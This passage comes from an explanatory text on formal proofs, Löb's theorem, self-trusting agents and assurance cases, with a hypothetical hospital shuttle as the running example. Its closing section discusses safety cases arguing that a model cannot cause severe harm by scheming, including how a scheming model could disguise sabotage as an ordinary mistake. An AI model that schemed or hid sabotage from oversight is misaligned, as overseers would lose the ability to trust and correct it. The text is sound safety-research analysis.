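For a delivery robot, the specification might be that it never hits a person while moving faster than walking pace. The world model would cover the robot's brakes, the range of its sensors, and how people move. If the model assumes that nobody moves faster than two metres per second, the proof covers people who walk but not a child who runs.

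Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by saying that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model stays safe for n real steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε at one in 10,000, this bound is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps but only 0.37 for 10,000. The guarantee still depends on testing, because justifying that value of ε takes about 30,000 independent steps without an error in the model, by the rule for failure-free tests.

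They also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that such reliability would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker because a planner only needs to predict the results of one plan and can revise it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to understand or check the planner's model.

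People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible human behaviour, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe for all of it. If that range includes people who throw themselves at a robot, no moving robot can be proved safe. The range can exclude such people, but then the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, as seL4's list of assumptions shows. But the assumptions anyone can defend may not be strong enough for a useful guarantee.

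Specifications may also be subject to *Goodhart's law*, under which a measure that works well may stop working when it becomes a target. A robot that has to minimise recorded late deliveries could record deliveries before making them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with properties that are easier to state, such as a DNA synthesiser being provably unable to make certain pathogens, and using AI to propose and criticise specifications. They add, correctly, that most other approaches need a formal objective too. But a rough objective may still make a system better on average, while a proof based on a rough specification can guarantee the wrong thing.

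By late 2026, AI had made verifiers much more powerful, as the proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries show. The world models in those proofs describe processors, operating systems and attackers, and the specifications concern crashes and secrecy. Neither the models nor the specifications cover a robot among hospital visitors or a chatbot's advice. For AI agents, the nearest use of such proofs is probably to verify the ordinary software around them.

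### Löb's theorem

seL4's proofs also assume that the logic behind them is consistent. It would be reassuring to prove in the logic itself that all its proofs are sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that this is impossible.

Let T be a consistent theory, consisting of axioms and rules of inference, that includes enough arithmetic. One can encode statements and proofs as numbers, so T can express claims about its own proofs. Let Prov(P) stand for "there is a proof of P in T". Löb's theorem is:

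If T proves Prov(P) → P, then T proves P.

The formula Prov(P) → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only if it also proves P.

The argument uses three facts about T, two of which resemble the rules for combining and checking evidence in justification logic:

- **Checking.** If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- **Combining.** T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
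- **Checking within T.** T proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

It also uses a statement L that refers to itself. By a method of Kurt Gödel's, one can construct L so that T proves it equivalent to Prov(L) → P. In words, L means "if this statement is provable, then P". The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose T proves Prov(P) → P.
2. T proves L → (Prov(L) → P), by the construction of L.
3. By checking and combining, T proves that if Prov(L), then Prov(Prov(L) → P).
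4. T also proves that if Prov(L), then Prov(Prov(L)). Combining this with step 3, T proves Prov(L) → Prov(P).
5. From steps 1 and 4, T proves Prov(L) → P.
6. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and by checking it proves Prov(L).
7. From steps 5 and 6, T proves P.

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Since T can disprove it, Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

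A reasoner can still accept a proof it already has. If Rocq has checked a proof that a program can't crash, a reasoner using the same logic can repeat the proof and reach the same conclusion. The difficulty is with proofs that the reasoner hasn't seen yet.

### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined what this means for an agent that acts only when it has a proof. Suppose a program controls the robot's drug drawer and takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule. It might reason like this:

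1. The new program will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action of the new program will be safe.

The old program can establish step 1 by examining the new program's code. But it can't prove step 2 in general because of Löb's theorem, a problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Löbian obstacle*. If it could instead check every action the new program might take, it would have much less need for a faster successor. The obstacle also affects an agent that wants to rely on proofs it will find later.

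Adding step 2 to T as an axiom doesn't help if the axiom also covers proofs that use it. The new theory would then assume its own soundness for every statement about safety, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every such statement, true or false.

The agent can instead give its successor a weaker theory. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus axioms stating that T<sub>0</sub> is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>99</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>98</sub>. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and the last one can't approve a successor. This may be tolerable for engineering purposes, because one could start at T<sub>1,000,000</sub>, but it is a strange limit for an agent that is supposed to improve itself.

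Benja Fallenstein proposed a way for both agents to use the same theory. An agent acts only if it can prove that the world will stay safe for the next κ steps, where κ is an unspecified whole number. If the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may infer the same statement about κ − 1. If a successor takes over after one step, it will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, from which the present agent may infer safety for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step before the handover gives the required κ steps. The method works only for goals that allow this kind of countdown, such as "keep the drawer shut outside the wards", and not for goals such as "deliver the insulin eventually".

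Goals without a deadline also show why unlimited trust in a successor would be a mistake. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent must ensure that a button is eventually pressed. Each day, it proves that its successor will ensure this, so it leaves the button alone. Every successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. A theory that allowed this reasoning would have proved the false claim that the button is eventually pressed.

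Another way around the obstacle is to replace proof with high probability, since the obstacle applies only to agents that require proof. For example, an engineer who replaces a robot's software after a thousand good test runs doesn't need to prove that the new version's reasoning is sound.

### Self-trust without proof

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, develops a theory of such probabilities. It describes an algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. For example, a logical inductor can assign a probability to a conjecture about prime numbers before anyone has proved it.

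One can treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm must then set its prices so that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

A reasoner that trusts itself should expect its later beliefs to be better informed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this takes more than today's probability matching the average of the probabilities the reasoner expects tomorrow. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.5 today, and expects to give it 0 tomorrow if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average is still 0.5, even though the reasoner expects to be completely wrong.

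Logical inductors satisfy a stronger condition. A logical inductor's present probability for a statement, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least about p. These probabilities act as prices at which traders can buy and sell. If the present price were only 0.60 given a later price above 0.90, a trader could buy on that condition now and sell later at a profit. If such opportunities kept arising, the profits would have no limit, so the algorithm must eventually correct its prices.

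The word "about" is essential because a statement can refer to its own probability. An example is "a year from now, this statement will have a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner knew that the later probability would be exactly 0.5, it would know that the statement was false and give it a probability of 0, but exact self-trust would require at least 0.5. Logical inductors avoid this contradiction because the condition on the later probability blurs the boundary slightly, so the reasoner doesn't learn exactly which side of 0.5 that probability will fall on.

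This result doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that its reasoning is sound. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that may take, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The trust extends only to later beliefs of the same algorithm. If a drawer controller worked this way, it could take its own later verdict of "safe with probability 0.99" as grounds for about 0.99 confidence today. It would still need evidence about a program with a different design before handing over control to it.

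## Proofs, tests and doubts combined in an assurance case

A hospital with a proof about one part of a vehicle and test results for another may still need a reason to think the whole vehicle is safe. An *assurance case* sets out that reason as a structured argument, with a main claim, sub-claims that together support it, and evidence for the sub-claims. An *argument step* explains why the items below it support the claim above, and a *side-condition* states what else must be true for the step to work. When the main claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case.

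Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) report in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that technical standards and regulations require assurance cases in several industries, including rail signalling, nuclear power and defence. The quality of the arguments varies. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules for building and judging them.

### A shuttle that has to stop

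Suppose a hospital wants to run a driverless shuttle between two buildings. The main claim is that when a pedestrian steps into the road at least 15 metres ahead, the shuttle stops in time on at least 99.9% of occasions. The engineers offer three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Support |
|---|---|
| *Braking:* the shuttle never exceeds 20 km/h, and it stops within 15 metres if the detector reports the pedestrian within half a second and the road has normal grip | A proof about the control program |
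| *Detection:* the detector reports the pedestrian within half a second on at least 99.9% of occasions | 2,995 staged crossings without a miss |
| *Use:* the road has normal grip on every occasion | An assumption |

"Normal grip" means the brakes can reduce the shuttle's speed by 3 metres per second every second. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels 2.8 metres in the first half second and another 5.1 metres while braking, so it stops after 7.9 metres.

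The two side-conditions are that the real brakes behave as the proof's model describes and that the staged crossings resemble real ones. If these and all three sub-claims are true, the main claim must also be true.

### Deductive steps and weighed evidence

A step of this kind is *deductive*. Many assurance cases use *inductive* steps, in which the sub-claims make the main claim probable but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished case to be deductive if possible. This turns each doubt into a statement that somebody can examine, although the doubt remains. An engineer who argued inductively might go straight from "the control program and the detector both work" to "the shuttle stops" without mentioning the road.

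Deduction can't establish the sub-claims at the bottom of the case, which depend on measurements and experience. Here the assessor has to weigh the evidence, by asking how much more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | denial of the claim) ].

For example, a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 has about a 97% chance of passing all 2,995 staged crossings, and one that misses one in 1,000 has a 5% chance. A pass is about 19 times as probable with the better detector. But if the developers had trained the detector on the same staged scenes, it would probably pass however badly it performed elsewhere. The ratio would then be close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so a pass would be almost no evidence that the detector is reliable.

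Evidence can have little weight even when the claim it supports ends up very probable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example with invented numbers in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Their assumptions make the software 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Correct software passes the tests 98.5% of the time, and incorrect software passes 33% of the time. A pass therefore only triples the odds that the software is correct, which raises the probability to 99.5%.

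Once the evidence for a sub-claim is strong enough, the assessor treats the sub-claim as true and reasons from it. As in the lottery paradox, many small doubts can then add up unnoticed to a large one.

### When somebody finds ice

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types:

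- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as a faulty timer at the staged crossings.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that every crossing took place in daylight.

Suppose a reviewer reads the groundskeeper's log and finds that the road was icy on several January mornings. This finding rebuts the sub-claim about use. If ice cuts the braking rate to 1 metre per second every second, the shuttle needs 18.2 metres to stop.

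The sub-claim about use now has no support, so the main claim has none either. The detector did pass its tests, and the proof is still correct because it covers only roads with normal grip. But further proofs about normal roads, or another thousand crossings on dry tarmac, would not restore support for the main claim.

The engineers can try to refute the defeater, for instance by showing that the log is about a different road. They can also change the shuttle and its case, perhaps by limiting the speed to 10 km/h whenever the temperature is below 3 °C. At that speed, the shuttle stops in 5.2 metres even on ice. The change needs a new proof and a new sub-claim that the shuttle slows down whenever there is ice. A reviewer may object to this sub-claim because ice can survive in the shade when the thermometer reads 5 °C.

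The remaining option is to accept the defeater as a *residual doubt*, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow only if the risk is negligible or the engineers can keep it acceptably small. If there is ice on one occasion in 500, the shuttle could fail on up to 0.3% of occasions, three times the permitted rate, so the engineers can't accept this doubt. They must also consider how many small doubts they are accepting, because ten minor warnings from a code-analysis program may be acceptable when a hundred are not.

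### Could new information overturn the case?

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the justification in a finished case should be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Unlike most definitions of trust, this is explicitly a rule about when somebody *should* believe a claim. It is more demanding than passing a test because it requires a search for reasons to think the claim is false.

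A list of doubts cannot include those that nobody has thought of. The shuttle's case may have looked indefeasible until the reviewer opened the groundskeeper's log. In practice, an outsider can judge only how thorough the search for doubts was and who carried it out. Barrett and colleagues recommend separating the roles as a court does, with the developers arguing for the system and opponents, first inside the organisation and then outside it, trying to defeat the argument.

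Engineers disagree about whether successfully answering a defeater adds confidence or only restores the confidence that people had before. Diemert and colleagues describe both views. Supporters of the view that it adds confidence have proposed reporting a score such as "seven of eight defeaters resolved". A developer could improve that score by raising trivial doubts and answering them. But if a hostile reviewer searches hard and finds only answerable objections, that is surely some evidence that the case is sound.

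### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a safety case about cyber misuse. The main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One part of the argument, with invented details, concerns new kinds of attack that the system makes possible. The developer is supposed to notice such an attack and take the system offline within seven days:

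1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

Each of these sub-claims has evidence and a side-condition, which makes six components. The seventh is a side-condition for the whole step, which requires that there is no delay between the stages. One defeater is that the company may not follow its emergency procedure under pressure, even if it did in a drill.

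How confident must the developer be in each component to have 95% confidence in all seven together? There are two rules for this. The *product rule* multiplies the confidences, and the *sum-of-doubts rule* adds up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. If every component has confidence p, then:

- Product: p<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so p = 0.95<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 0.9927.
- Sum of doubts: 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929.

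So Barrett and colleagues are right that both rules require about 99.3%. They doubt anyone could reach that level when predicting what executives will do in a crisis. A full safety case would be harder still, since a hundred components would each need about 99.95%.

Only the product rule assumes that the components are independent, so they are wrong that both rules do. The chance that at least one claim is false can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances, however the claims are related. Subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 therefore always gives a lower limit on the chance that all the claims are true. This limit is exact when no two of the claims can be false together.

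The relationship between the doubts can matter a great deal. With 95% confidence in each of seven components, confidence in all of them is:

| Relationship between the doubts | Confidence in all seven |
|---|---|
| No two components can be false together | 65% |
| Independent | 70% |
| All true or all false together | 95% |

The requirement of 99.3% is therefore close to the worst case. If every doubt had the same cause, such as one overworked team handling all three stages, 95% confidence in each component could be enough. The main claim may also be true even if a component is false. For instance, the developer may take two days to detect an attack and still switch the system off within the week.

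Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example. They multiply confidence in detection by confidence in updating *given detection*, and then by confidence in removal *given both*, because the three steps happen in sequence. This makes the product exact without assuming independence. The illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% give about 22%, while summing the doubts gives a confidence of 0.

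To get such figures, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o mini, playing 40 kinds of expert, to estimate how likely each defeater was to stand. The estimate was 67% for the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. When the researchers repeated the exercise, the estimates typically varied by only about five percentage points. The method is therefore reproducible, but agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

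### Should confidence be a number?

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves no longer recommend either rule for general use. Under both, confidence falls with every claim that is less than certain, so a thorough case can look worse than a careless one. Their 2025 report instead chooses a formula according to how the sub-claims support the main claim. For three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the results include:

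| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a different situation | Average, weighted 50:30:20 | 0.865 |
| Each is an independent route to the same conclusion | Product of doubts, subtracted from 1 | 0.997 |

The same three numbers give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of formula can matter more than the numbers.

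Some of the recommended choices are questionable. Bloomfield and Rushby use the weighted average when a case deals with hazards separately. In their example, confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% for three situations give a weighted average of 90.5%. This is right if exactly one of the situations will arise. But if the claim is that the vehicle can handle all three, confidence in it should be no higher than 80%, the confidence in its weakest part.

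There is a similar problem with independent routes. In another of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if the two methods are independent. The assessor multiplies this by 90%, the confidence that they are independent, and gets 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. It would be better to use the 95% from testing for the 10% chance that the methods are not independent, which gives about 99% overall.

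Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. In one, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor using their method would reject such a case before calculating anything, because the assessor must first check that every sub-claim and side-condition is credible. This check is a good defence against sub-claims that aren't credible, but it doesn't correct a formula that gives wrong results for credible ones.

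Practitioners are mostly sceptical of numerical methods too. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, recruited through the researchers' professional contacts. Barrett and colleagues counted one who favoured numerical methods, 13 who had negative views and five who had no clear opinion. The interviewees most often used review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists.

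A rough number can still help with a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk:

R = P<sub>ok</sub> × R<sub>ok</sub> + (1 − P<sub>ok</sub>) × R<sub>not ok</sub>

P<sub>ok</sub> is confidence that the argument is correct, and the other two terms are the risks if it is correct and if it isn't. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident that the shuttle's argument is correct. If it is, the shuttle fails on 0.1% of occasions, and otherwise on perhaps 5%. The overall risk is 0.345%, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Halving the detector's failure rate would reduce the overall risk to about 0.30%, but halving the doubt about the argument would reduce it to about 0.22%. The hospital should therefore pay for another reviewer before it pays for more staged crossings. This recommendation would hold even if the guesses were fairly far off.

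### Checking a case by computer

Most assurance cases are in ordinary language, which makes inconsistencies hard to find. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to translate cases into logic programs. Each statement gets labels for its object, property and environment. For the shuttle, these might be "detector", "reports pedestrians in time" and "campus road in daylight". Software turns the labelled case into rules, and a reasoning program called s(CASP) tries to derive the main claim from them.

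The program uses *negation as failure*, meaning it treats any statement it can't derive as false. A rule can therefore include the condition that no defeater stands. When the reviewer adds the ice as a defeater, the program withdraws the main claim and shows which step failed. Ordinary deductive logic doesn't allow this kind of withdrawal, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

Murugesan and colleagues illustrate the errors they look for with an argument that Tim, a student, is a safe driver who can take a teenager to a football game. One sub-claim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial praising his driving mentions a minor one. His licence may come from a different state, and the argument includes nothing about the condition of his car. The researchers have also applied the method to ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones, and to cases from aviation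 and nuclear power.

Such a program could detect that the shuttle's tests cover daylight while the main claim covers day and night. But it depends on labels from a person or a language model and, like the safeguard for passport applications, can't account for anything that nobody has recorded.

### Safety cases in 2026

Safety cases now feature in the safety policies of leading AI developers, according to Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend:

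1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm in this way.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine the case, spending about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clear structure but reported missing side-conditions, unresolved defeaters and no definition of "severe harm". They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model.

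The reviewers' main objection is to the first premise, which rests on the claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. They offer two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike failure is a serious rebutting defeater, since a scheming model could disguise sabotage as an ordinary mistake. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because the loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

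The case may also soon become invalid, because developers are trying to build models that understand their circumstances better. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state which observations would invalidate it.

Later work tries to make doubts more visible. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops a case that builds on DeepMind's but relies more on human oversight and other safeguards. Its list of defeaters includes one against its own target of 1 in 10,000, because nobody has derived that figure or assessed confidence in it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt, with its severity and the assumptions behind it. Anyone who dismisses a doubt has to record why, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

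Vehicle regulators use many of the same elements. Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) describes how the European Union approves automated driving systems by limiting the conditions in which they may operate, testing them in chosen scenarios and monitoring them after sale. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) notes that, under Britain's draft safety principles, vehicles should also operate within defined limits. In an assurance case, operating limits are assumptions about use, and monitoring continues the search for defeaters after approval.

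Eriksson objects that the European approach leaves the uncertainty unresolved at approval and makes the public subjects of an experiment. Some of that is unavoidable, because no review will anticipate every defeater. But the shuttle's engineers had written down their assumption about grip, and the hospital could have compared it with the groundskeeper's log before carrying passengers.
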